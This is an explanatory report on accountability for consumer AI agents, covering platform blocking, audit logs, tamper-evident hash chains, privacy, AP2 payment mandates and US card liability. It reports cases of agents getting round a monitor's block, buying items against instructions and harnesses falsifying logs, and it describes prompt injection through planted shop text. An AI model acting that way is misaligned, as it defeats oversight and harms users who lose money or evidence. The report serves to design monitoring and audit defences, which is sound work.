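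Amazon has a commercial interest in refusing outside agents. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and a customer whose agent goes straight to the right product may never see an advert. Amazon has also complained that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages, and it offers shopping agents of its own. Amazon's spokesperson compared outside agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app usually sells the restaurant's food to the app's own customers, whereas Muse's users are signed in to their existing Amazon accounts.

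Platforms have a stronger case for identifying agents than for blocking them. Faulty agents and stolen accounts are reasons to know which agent is acting, and sometimes to stop it, but they don't justify refusing every agent that identifies itself. Hiding an agent is also a poor defence for its provider. Muse lost access to the shop despite hiding, and when hiding does work, it deprives the user of evidence.

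### Can a platform recognise an agent without being able to block it?

One technical approach would be to identify the agent only after a dispute. A browser such as Comet could attach a sealed label to every request, recording whether the user or the agent made it. The shop would store the labels but could not read them unless the user disputed an order and released a key. Because the sealed labels would all look alike, the shop could not use them to block agents in advance. But it also could not use them to pause an agent that was ordering everything twice, and it could still refuse everyone who used that browser.

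Cryptography could let an agent prove that an approved provider runs it without revealing which one. A shop then couldn't block one rival's agent while admitting others. It could still block all outside agents and admit only its own, and it would have to ask someone else which provider was responsible for a fault.

Under either design, a platform that can recognise an agent in time to stop a harmful order can also stop a harmless one. A law could better separate recognition from refusal by requiring the agent to identify itself and limiting the platform's reasons for refusing it.

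European banking already has such a rule. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer can let a licensed outside company see a payment account or start a payment from it. The company must identify itself to the bank. The bank can refuse access only if it has justified, evidence-backed reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use, and it must report the refusal to the regulator.

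Online shops in the United States have no comparable general duty. Under a similar rule for shops, someone would have to decide which agents qualify and whether a shop refused an agent because of fraud or advertising. Licensing could also favour large companies such as Meta over an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, which may have no company to apply for a licence.

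## What must a log contain to show what happened, and what does it cost in privacy?

When the account platform can't tell an agent from its user, the agent provider's action log may be the only evidence of who sent an email. Whether that log can settle a dispute depends on which details it contains, who wrote it and whether anyone could have changed it since. But a more detailed log also reveals more about the user and the people they write to.

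### Five conditions for a log that can settle a dispute

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach and defend a verdict. The verdict has to state what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and how trustworthy the evidence is.

Action recoverability means that the log contains enough detail to reconstruct each action. An entry such as "Placed an order at 2:10 a.m." shows that a purchase happened, but not whether the agent bought one water filter or two. The paper therefore separately measures the share of actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields recorded for each logged action. If all ten of an agent's orders appear, but each entry gives only the time and shop and omits the item and price, the log scores 100% on the first measure and 50%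 on the second.

Lifecycle coverage concerns what happened around the action. Suppose an agent tries to email the user's bank statement to the landlord and a monitor blocks it. The agent then rewrites the email, and the user approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the block. The paper leaves open whether a log with no approval in it means that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval.

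A detailed log can still lack a field needed to answer a particular question, a problem the paper calls policy checkability. To test the rule "email only my landlord", an auditor needs the recipient's address in every entry. Without it, the auditor can't determine whether the agent followed the rule, however many other entries the log contains. Policy checkability covers only rules that a program can check, such as "buy nothing without approval", and not rules like "don't tell my landlord anything embarrassing".

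Assigning responsibility for an action requires a record of everyone and everything that contributed to it. For example, an agent asked to buy a filter might start a helper to compare prices, and the helper might use another company's plug-in, which picks the seller. If the log records only that the helper clicked "Buy", no one can later work out that the plug-in chose the seller.

A log is of little use if the provider can secretly change "two filters" to "one filter" after the user complains. Nian and colleagues call protection against such changes evidence integrity and grade it on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit the log undetected. The second level prevents entries from being deleted or reordered. The third links the entries mathematically so that a change to one can be detected from the rest. The highest adds digital signatures that an outsider can check.

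### Can agents keep such logs?

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three kinds of evidence, all from tools they built themselves. None of it comes from a consumer product, and they did not fully audit any system.

They began by scanning six well-known open-source agent projects with a program that examines code without running it. The program reported 617 security weaknesses and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. They reason that software with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't examine the projects' logs, and an insecure agent could in principle still keep good records of attacks.

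The second kind of evidence is more useful to anyone building a consumer agent. A program called Aegis intercepts each request the model makes to use a tool, before other software carries it out. Aegis checks the full request against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record in each case. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared, but also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless requests (1.2%). At the invented rate of 40 actions a day used earlier, that would mean about one false alarm every two days.

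Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each request, and 99% of requests took no more than 23.1 milliseconds longer. A user wouldn't notice this delay, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Delay is therefore not a plausible reason for a provider to leave the recipient or the quantity out of its log.

The last experiments dealt with missing logs. The researchers slightly altered how each agent in a group chose its words, in a pattern that someone with the right key could detect later. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the text to the right agent. In a separate test that removed every agent's identifier, it was right only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, although the other methods were right at most 4.2% of the time. The method might show which helper wrote a sentence in an email to the landlord, but it can't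 show whether anyone sent the email or how many filters an agent ordered.

### What would prove that every action is logged?

Meta promises that Muse's audit trail covers "everything". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, October 2026) argues that a claim like this can't be tested until someone has specified the exact rule, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. A testable version of Meta's promise might be "every email that Muse sent from this account in November appears in the audit trail with its recipient and text".

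The log alone can't prove even this version. An agent that sent 11 emails in November and logged them all would leave the same log as one that sent those 11 plus a twelfth it never recorded. An auditor who reads only the log can't distinguish the two cases, so any method that declares the log complete in the first will wrongly do so in the second. Zhao proves this formally and shows that signing the log makes no difference, because the signature covers only the entries in it.

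To support the claim that every external action is logged, an auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write and that every such action must pass through. Each log entry must include the details that determine what the action did, such as the recipient, and an identifier that links it to the second record. The auditor then checks that every entry in each record has a match in the other. An action that bypassed both records would still go undetected. Disproving the claim is much easier, since one email that the agent definitely sent but didn't log is enough.

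Draft standards don't yet require all of this. AIMS, the IETF draft on agent identity by Kasselman and others, lists seven fields as the minimum for an audit record. They include the action requested, but Zhao points out that they omit the details that determine its effect. An entry could show that an agent used the "send email" command at 2 p.m. with the user's permission, without giving the recipient's address. An auditor couldn't use it to check the landlord rule, and would struggle to match it to an email in the sent folder if two went out in the same minute. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, does ask developers to log such details.

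Another draft submitted to the IETF would link the request someone authorised to a digest (a short mathematical fingerprint) of the request the agent's software then sent. An auditor could use the digest to confirm the recipient and text, but only if someone still had a copy of them.

AIMS is stricter about approvals, stating that a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not authorisation by itself. Zhao illustrates the difference between the two with an invented company whose agent emails a document to a journalist. The agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. The company's policy requires permission from that server, so the email breaks the policy whatever the employee intended.

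Approval prompts in consumer agents mostly resemble that confirmation. The provider displays the prompt, receives the tap and writes the log entry, so if a user denies approving a second filter, the only record is the provider's. A shop or email platform could provide stronger evidence by asking the user for approval directly and storing the response with the exact item or recipient.

### Fourteen emails and one that nobody can explain

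The sent folder is the closest thing an individual has to an independent record of email. Suppose it shows 14 messages for one week. The user remembers writing two, and the agent's log lists 11, all of which match messages in the folder.

14 sent − 11 in the log − 2 written by the user = 1 unexplained

The auditor has to match the messages one by one, because totals can agree by accident. If the log also listed an email that the platform had rejected, it would have 12 entries. Adding the user's two would make 14, the same as the sent folder, although one email in that folder would still be unexplained. Ideally both records contain each message's ID. Otherwise the auditor has to compare recipients, times and text.

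| Sent folder | Action log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Email present | Matching entry | The agent sent it and recorded it correctly |
| Email present | Entry with different details | The log recorded the agent's plan instead of the result, or someone changed a record |
| Email present | No entry | The user, another program or an intruder sent it, or the log has a gap |
| No email | Entry present | The email failed to send, or someone deleted it afterwards |

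The next step is to open the unexplained email in the third row. A question to the landlord about the plumber suggests that the agent sent the email and the log failed to record it, while a request for money sent to everyone in the address book suggests a stolen account. Zhao gives a very similar invented example, in which a company's mail system shows four emails with attachments but the agent's signed log lists three. The verdict on the fourth is undecidable because a person might have used the same account.

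Now suppose the user isn't sure how many emails they wrote, and three of the 14 are missing from the log. If the user wrote all three, nothing is wrong, but the sent folder would look the same if something else had sent one of them. Rereading the emails may not help the user much if the agent imitates their style or if the message says only "Yes, Tuesday is fine".

The platform could remove the uncertainty by recording which program or signed-in session sent each message. If it marked 12 of the 14 as the agent's, the user would know that the log was missing one. Until platforms do this, a user can give the agent its own email address and never write from it. Every message in that sent folder should then appear in the log, and the user doesn't have to remember which messages they sent themselves.

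This comparison can't check which emails the agent read, because reading leaves nothing in the sent folder.

### How a log can reveal later changes

Reconciliation can reveal a missing email, but it can't show that the log is the one the provider wrote at the time. A tamper-evident log can show this by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code called a fingerprint. A small change to the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

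Each entry's fingerprint is computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). In the example below, someone changes the second entry after a complaint. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Text after the change | Recomputed fingerprint |
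|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emailed landlord | 7c1e | Emailed landlord | 7c1e |
| 2 | Ordered two filters | 03fa | Ordered one filter | 91c4 |
| 3 | Messaged friend | b95d | Messaged friend | 4ea0 |

If the person changes only the text, the auditor recomputes the second fingerprint, gets 91c4 and sees that the log still contains 03fa. If the person also replaces 03fa with 91c4, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches, because it depends on the second. Removing, inserting or reordering entries also breaks the chain.

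But whoever keeps the log can change an entry and recompute every fingerprint from that point on, producing a consistent chain in which the agent ordered one filter. The keeper can also delete the last few entries, because the remaining chain is still consistent.

An outside copy of the latest fingerprint exposes both tricks. If the provider had emailed b95d to the user that evening, the user could tell that a chain ending in 4ea0 had been rewritten. A real fingerprint is typically 32 bytes long, and one is enough to detect a change to any entry before it. The copy has to be kept where the provider can't alter it, such as in an email account at another company. With one copy a day, the provider could still rewrite entries made since the last copy without being detected.

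A fingerprint cannot show that an entry was false or missing from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent's harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to the harness and then made the harness falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

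Logs can also be incomplete when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected them, prompted the model again, and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this fault and a similar one left 19 records missing some of the model's calls, though each record looked complete.

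Careful reading isn't enough to find such gaps. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85%, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

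The researchers then kept a separate record of what passed between the harness and the model. Checking each record against the other exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The experiments used coding tasks in the researchers' own closed-off environment, so the success rate may not carry over to shopping in a live browser. Still, the results are a good reason to work on a second record before adding more protection to the first.

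In a consumer product, it matters who keeps the second record. By comparing Muse's own log with one from its monitor, Sentinel, Meta could expose faults in Muse's software and changes made by Muse itself, but this wouldn't reassure a user who suspected Meta. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

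### A log on the user's own computer

Zhang proposes that people should have a "Right to History", a complete and verifiable record of everything an agent does on their own machines. PunkGo, the system built to demonstrate the idea, arranges the fingerprints in a tree instead of a chain, which lets the user prove that one entry belongs to the log without revealing the others. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof takes 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes. A user could show a shop the entry for a disputed order while keeping every email private.

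PunkGo recorded most actions in 1.3 milliseconds or less and handled about 400 a second, far more than a personal agent needs. It also detected a change that Zhang made to a stored entry without going through PunkGo.

PunkGo's definition of a complete record has two important gaps. When an agent runs a program, PunkGo records the result the agent reports without checking it. It also leaves out actions it rejects. In one test, an agent made 20 attempts, five of them outside its permissions, and the log contained only the 15 permitted ones. Under the lifecycle condition, an auditor would want to see the other five. Zhang suggests recording rejected actions as an option.

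PunkGo can export its latest fingerprint to guard against someone with full control of the computer, but the user has to arrange for a third party to hold the exported copy.

### A second copy of the user's private life

The main objection to complete logs is that they are dangerous to keep. An agent that manages someone's email sees medical results, arguments with relatives and messages about money. If its log stores all of this, deleting an email from the mailbox leaves a copy in the log. A thief who obtains the log can read the emails without access to the mailbox, along with the user's orders and private messages. Nian and colleagues concede that detailed audit records can conflict with European data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest several remedies but haven't shown which would preserve enough evidence.

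The user, anyone who gets into the user's account, and the provider's employees may be able to read the log, though company rules and technical barriers limit employees' access. Courts can often order a provider to hand over what it holds. Sheasha writes that each Muse user's virtual machine is the main store for everything the user puts into Muse, but that Meta sends limited data elsewhere to run the language model and collect technical measurements. Securing the machine therefore doesn't protect every copy.

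Some of what Muse learns also leaves the machine as lessons. TIME found instructions telling Muse agents to "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when users respond best to a reminder. The agents are supposed to remove names and other identifying details first. Meta told the magazine that it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly from one user's machine to another. Even without names, a note about a tenant whose landlord refused to mend the boiler after a flood could identify both people to anyone in the building.

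Meta has promised stronger protection. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, describes privacy as a centrepiece of the company's new AI products and a major shift for a business built on customer data. But according to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch*, Muse launched without its strongest safeguard, Confidential VM, which Meta plans to add later in 2026. TIME reported on 6 October that encryption to keep even Meta out of users' data was still not available.

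Confidential virtual machines generally use processors that encrypt the machine's memory, so the company operating the computer can't read it. If Meta's version works this way, employees could no longer browse a user's log. The protection would also have to cover the separate computers that run the language model, since parts of the user's email go there. To investigate a suspicious email, Meta would need the user to find the relevant log entries and agree to share them.

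### Training on what the agent sees

A provider may also train its models on the data, which is separate from letting employees read it. In 2025 OpenAI trained on ordinary subscribers' ChatGPT conversations unless they switched this off, but by default it did not train on business customers' conversations. That year Anthropic asked Claude's individual users whether to allow training, with the switch already set to allow it, and said it would keep consenting users' data for up to five years. These defaults matter more with an agent, because a conversation can contain pages from the user's mailbox as well as the user's own questions.

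The rules that apply to the data can depend on how the agent gets it. Google has barred developers from training general AI models on Gmail data they get through its programming interface. That ban probably doesn't cover a screenshot of the same email taken in a browser. It is unclear whether Meta trains its models on Muse's session logs by default.

A provider could keep audit logs for investigating complaints separate from data for training and product improvement, and ask permission for each use separately. If agreeing to a complete log also means agreeing to training, careful users will turn the log off and lose the evidence of what the agent did.

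### People who never agreed to any of it

The log also contains messages from people who have never used the agent. A friend who writes to a Muse user about a divorce has no say in whether Muse reads the message. TIME reported that Muse also keeps notes on its users' contacts. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, writes that these contacts cannot opt out.

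Ordinary email has some of the same problem, since anyone can forward a friend's message or keep it for 20 years. But the friend could reasonably expect one person to read it, not software to file its contents under the friend's name. If that record is wrong, the friend probably won't find out.

More logging doesn't automatically help people an agent has harmed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or activity records, nine dealt clearly with privacy, and only one described a clear way for someone to challenge an action. One researcher did most of the classification, and companies may have unpublished procedures. Still, the pattern suggests that developers think of logs mainly as tools for finding faults, and much less as evidence for a person who has been harmed.

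### Keeping the evidence without keeping everything

Much of the privacy risk comes from logging what the agent reads. An email the agent sent is already in the sent folder, so logging its full text reveals relatively little more. Logging the full text of every message the agent opened could reproduce most of the mailbox. A provider could therefore log full details of what the agent sends, buys, posts or deletes, but only references to what it reads.

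A reference to an email might consist of the platform's message ID, the time and a fingerprint of the text. In a dispute, the user opens the original email and the auditor checks that its fingerprint matches. The auditor can also use fingerprints to test some rules without revealing the data. To check "email only my landlord", the auditor computes the fingerprint of the landlord's address and looks for any log entry with a different recipient fingerprint.

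An outsider could guess a short item, such as an address or a price, by trying likely values until one matched the fingerprint. Mixing a secret random value into each fingerprint prevents this. A harder problem is that a reference is useful only while the original exists. If the user deletes an email and the agent's log holds only its fingerprint, nobody can recover what the agent read.

Different people also need different parts of the record. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views of each action, all linked to the same identifier so that the versions can't drift apart. For an email to a landlord, the views might look like this:

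| Reader | What the view contains |
|---|---|
| User | Recipient, full text, time and anything that can still be undone |
| Provider's engineer | Steps, timings and error messages, without the text |
| Auditor | Recipient, permission, approval and the rule in force |
| Landlord | That an agent sent the email, which company runs it and how to request a correction |

The landlord's view, which would be new for most products, would let someone dispute a message without seeing the rest of the user's log. The provider would still have to decide who qualifies for each view, and someone posing as a landlord could try to use the correction service to learn about the user.

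Deleting logs quickly limits how much a thief or a court can obtain, but a user may not notice a wrong order until the card statement arrives. If the log is deleted after 30 days and the statement arrives on day 35, the evidence is gone. Shi and DiFranzo recommend different retention periods for different kinds of action, with a way to preserve the relevant entries once a dispute begins. A provider might keep one week of references to emails the agent read and several months of purchase details.

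Removing an entry outright would break the hash chain. Zhang suggests instead encrypting each entry with its own key and computing the fingerprints from the encrypted text. Destroying a key then makes its entry unreadable, but the fingerprints still match. PunkGo doesn't do this yet.

The user could also hold the log, either on a home computer or in the cloud under a key that the provider doesn't have. The provider couldn't read the log or train on it without the user's help. A shop might suspect the user of editing the log before making a complaint, but a fingerprint of the log that someone else had stored earlier would show whether it had changed since. The user has to make backups, and anyone who shares the computer may be able to read the log. The log would also contain the friend's messages about the divorce, and the friend could no longer ask a company to delete them.

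## How are an agent's purchases recorded, and who pays for a wrong one?

A purchase leaves better evidence than an email or a social media post because several companies record the payment. When an agent pays by card, the shop sends the charge to its payment processor, which passes it through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. Each of them keeps records, partly because customers dispute charges. The issuer can reverse a disputed payment, whereas no similar process exists for an email sent to the wrong person. The shop can contest the reversal with evidence such as the order and proof of delivery.

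Most of these companies are independent of the agent provider, so a card statement can reveal a purchase missing from the agent's log. But the issuer usually sees only the shop, the amount and the time, not the items. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A mandate, a digitally signed statement of what a user authorised an agent to buy, could fill both gaps.

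### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on the standard is continuing at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for sign-in standards. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and try to limit the damage it can do.

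AP2 uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate, described in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, contains the shop's signed description of the order, which in the page's example includes the item, price, delivery method and return policy. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the payment mandate to name the shop, the amount and the card or other means of payment. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the same signed order, so an attacker can't use the user's approval of one basket to pay for another.

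If the user is available at checkout, the purchase goes roughly as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed description of the order.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved.
3. The screen shows the user the order and the payment. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates.
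4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet. That company checks the mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate. The shop checks that the mandate matches the current basket and starts the payment.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. The processor and the shop then each sign a receipt.

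In the third step, the user sees the order as the shop signed it and not the agent's summary of it.

### What changes when the user is absent

A user might instead ask the agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100. There is no final order to approve yet, so the user approves "open" mandates, which contain limits. When the agent finds a suitable pair, it signs the final mandates itself.

| | User present | User absent |
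|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The final order and payment | Limits on the order and payment |
| Who signs the final mandates | The trusted surface, on the user's behalf | The agent, with its own key |
| What the shop checks | That the mandate matches the order | That it matches, and that the order is within the user's limits |

Payment limits can include a price range, a total budget, a list of permitted shops and a range of dates. Version 0.2 of AP2 defines only two kinds of limit on the order itself: the permitted shops, and the acceptable items with their quantities. The wallet or payment network checks the payment limits, so the shop doesn't need to know that the user would have paid up to $100.

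An open mandate names the agent's public key, which stops anyone else from using a stolen copy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The mandate in AP2's example expires after one hour, but an agent waiting for a sale could need several weeks. The agent may not reuse an open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of its previous attempt. This rule should prevent a duplicate order like the one for two water filters, if the software guarding the agent's key enforces it.

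A shop that is unsure what the user wants can refuse to proceed until the user returns and approves the final order. AP2 suggests this for requests that don't specify an exact product.

### What an investigator could prove

In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the fingerprint of the signed order, checks that it matches both mandates, and then checks the signatures, the limits and the two receipts. If everything matches, the shop can't plausibly deny offering those goods at that price, and the user will struggle to argue that the payment was for something else. Refusals also leave evidence, because if the agent had tried to buy a $140 pair, the wallet would have had to return a signed error message.

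Neither mandate has a field for the user's original request, so an investigator can see what the user approved but not what they asked for. The signature may also not be the user's, because AP2 lets a shop trust the agent provider to obtain the user's consent and sign with the provider's own key, as long as the agent can't reach that key. If the user denies ever seeing the approval screen, the mandate proves only that the provider vouched for the approval.

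The third weakness is that no company is sure to have both mandates, except perhaps the agent provider. The shop receives the checkout mandate, while the wallet, network and processor receive the payment mandate. AP2's specification does not define how long each company must keep its mandate or how an investigator would obtain it. A bank could therefore confirm that a $96 payment was within the limit without learning the shoe size.

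### The wrong shoes for $96

Suppose a user who wears a size 9 asks an agent for "running shoes under $100." The agent chooses three models at one shop. It takes the size from an old receipt for a gift and lists each model in size 8. The approval screen shows the names of the shoes and the price limit, and the user approves. Overnight, the agent buys one pair for $96 in a final sale, so the shop won't take it back.

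| Condition | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted shop | The shop on the user's list | Met |
| Acceptable item | A product code on the user's list | Met |
| Quantity | One pair | Met |
| Price under $100 | $96 | Met |
| Correct size | Size 8, as part of the product code | Nobody checked |
| Returnable | "Final sale" in the shop's signed order | Nobody checked |

Every signature is valid and the agent stayed within every limit, but the user has shoes that don't fit and can't be returned. A perfect record would make the user's complaint harder to win, because it shows that the user approved that exact product code.

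The example is similar to AP2's own. In its sample open mandate, the item's title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the size appears only in a long product code. The title in the final order includes the size, but a sleeping user doesn't see that order before the agent buys the shoes.

Better software could prevent this mistake. The approval screen could show the size in large type, and AP2 lets developers define new limits, so they could add "must be returnable". But someone has to think of each condition beforehand. Few people would think to specify that both shoes in a pair should be the same colour, because a human shopper wouldn't need to be told.

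If the user did type "size 9" in the chat, only the agent provider's log is likely to show it. The conversation is therefore the most important evidence in the case, and the provider that holds it also has the most to lose from it.

Businesses that promote mandates are fairly open about whom the mandates help. In the technical rules for placing orders, UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes the checkout mandate as proof that "protects business" and the payment mandate as proof that "protects funds". PayPal, which plans to use AP2, ties accountability to entities "such as the user, merchant or the issuer, and not the agent", and its examples don't include the company that runs the agent.

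### Tracking without a remedy

Google's tracking of an agent's spending is "no help" when the agent buys something the user didn't approve, according to the headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). The article, by Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of an agent that is told to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and buys one anyway. The shop has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction.

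Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that every company stores with its part of the record. The agent provider would sign a statement of the task's limits, and the shop would check it before accepting payment. The user would get a plain-language receipt showing, for instance, that the agent tried to buy a shirt and the shop refused. In the article, which Stuff reprinted as *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Luitel acknowledges that AP2 meets some of these requirements but notes that it "does not decide who bears the loss".

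The headline goes too far. If the shirt shop used AP2, it would have to refuse an order without a valid mandate, so AP2 could prevent that purchase. The criticism fits the shoes much better, since AP2 would allow that purchase and document it thoroughly, but the user would have to seek a refund elsewhere. A technical standard probably couldn't do more, because contracts and law determine who pays.

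### Visa, Mastercard and American Express

The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, mainly helps a shop recognise an approved agent through signed web requests like those described earlier. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives each one a token to use in place of the card number, so the issuer can tell that an agent made the payment. Mastercard has since worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a signed record of the user's instructions that resembles AP2's mandates.

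In spring 2026, American Express announced that it would protect US cardholders from charges caused by the errors of agents registered with it. American Express issues many of its own cards and runs the network, so it can promise refunds more easily than Visa or Mastercard, which depend on thousands of banks. The value of the promise depends on what counts as an error. Buying size 8 shoes after the user asked for size 9 surely should count. If the user never mentioned a size, American Express could reasonably argue that the agent followed its instructions.

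Shops and banks would find these records easier to use if the schemes worked together. Visa and Mastercard are working on this with the payments company Ant International, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026). *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that EMVCo, the large card networks' jointly owned standards body, is developing a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised.

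### US rules on unauthorised payments

US law limits what a cardholder can lose to unauthorised payments. Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act and debit cards under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the limits differ:

| Type of card | When the user reports the problem | Most the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | At any time | $50 |
| Debit | Within two business days of learning that the card or login was lost or stolen | $50 |
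| Debit | Later than that | $500 |
| Debit | More than 60 days after the bank sent the statement | No limit on further losses that an earlier report would have prevented |

Visa's and Mastercard's own policies generally reduce these amounts to zero. All of these protections apply only to unauthorised payments. If the $96 charge for the shoes is unauthorised, the user loses at most $50 and probably nothing, but if it is authorised, the user can lose the full $96.

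Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed, normally within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. That ground doesn't apply here, because the shop agreed to send a size 8 and did.

### Is it unauthorised if the user let the agent in?

Neither law was written with AI agents in mind. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, describes the legal protections as "murky", and Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) notes that there is generally no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. The closest guide is the existing rules for lending someone a card, which are unfavourable to the lender.

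For debit cards, the rules on unauthorized payments exclude payments by anyone to whom the customer gave the card, code or other means of access. Official guidance adds that if this person spends more than the customer allowed, the customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. If a court treated an agent like a relative who borrowed the card, a user who had handed over the login would have to pay even for purchases they hadn't allowed. Such a user should tell the bank immediately, as well as disconnect the agent.

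Under credit card law, a charge is authorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which depends largely on state law. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's conduct led the shop to reasonably believe that they had permission. In *Martin v. American Express*, a 1978 case from Alabama, a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and, by his own account, told the associate to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised charges did not apply, because the cardholder had authorised the associate to use the card.

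However, an agent is not a relative or a business associate. Both laws cover use by another "person", which can include a company but probably not software. A bank could argue that the agent is only the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit decided under a different law in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, and that the user therefore made the payment. The user could reply that a tool is malfunctioning if it does the opposite of what it was told, and that users don't authorise malfunctions. It is unclear which argument would win.

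The user's case is stronger if an attacker was involved. Under the debit card rules, a payment is unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery, and the customer's carelessness does not increase their liability. Suppose a fake shop uses planted text to make an agent spend $96 on shoes that don't exist. The user never meant to give the attacker anything, but a bank might argue that the fraud rule doesn't apply because the agent used the card and password itself and the attacker never obtained them.

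In a lawsuit over either kind of card, the issuer has to prove that the payment was authorised. That can be difficult now because the issuer doesn't see the user's instructions. Mandates would make it easier, which would hurt the user with the wrong shoes, but they would help a user whose agent broke its limits.

Some banks are assigning liability before the courts do. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a consultant's blog, reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some of the world's biggest banks are warning customers to be careful with shopping agents. A bank can't use its terms to remove federal protection against unauthorised payments, but it can write terms that treat giving an agent access as authorising everything the agent buys, and many customers would not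 know to challenge that. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly.

### Buying with a card the shop already has

Many agent purchases involve no mandate. The agent opens a shop where the user is already signed in, puts an item in the basket and clicks "Buy now". The shop then charges the user's saved card. To the card issuer, this looks like the user buying from a shop they have used before.

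| Who keeps it | What the record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | The request, and perhaps the clicks and a screenshot | Independent proof that the record is accurate |
| Shop | The item, price, address and device | Whether an agent placed the order, and on what instructions |
| Issuer | The shop, amount and time | The item and the instructions |

If a user reports an agent's purchase as fraud, the shop may be able to defeat the claim. Under a Visa rule in force since 2023, it can do so in some cases by showing two earlier purchases that the customer did not dispute and that share certain details with the new one, such as the network address and the delivery address. A purchase made by an agent in the user's own browser will match on both, but one made by an agent in a provider's cloud often won't, because the agent's network address differs from the user's.

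The user should describe the problem accurately. A user who reports fraud when the agent simply chose the wrong size could lose the dispute, and some shops close the accounts of customers whose claims they consider false. It is usually better to ask the shop for a refund first, then the agent provider, after saving the conversation and any screenshots.

A single-use card, such as the one Muse can get from Link, is safer than a saved card. If the issuer limits it to one shop and a maximum amount, a hijacked agent can't spend more or pay someone else, though it can still buy the wrong size.

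### Contracts that software makes

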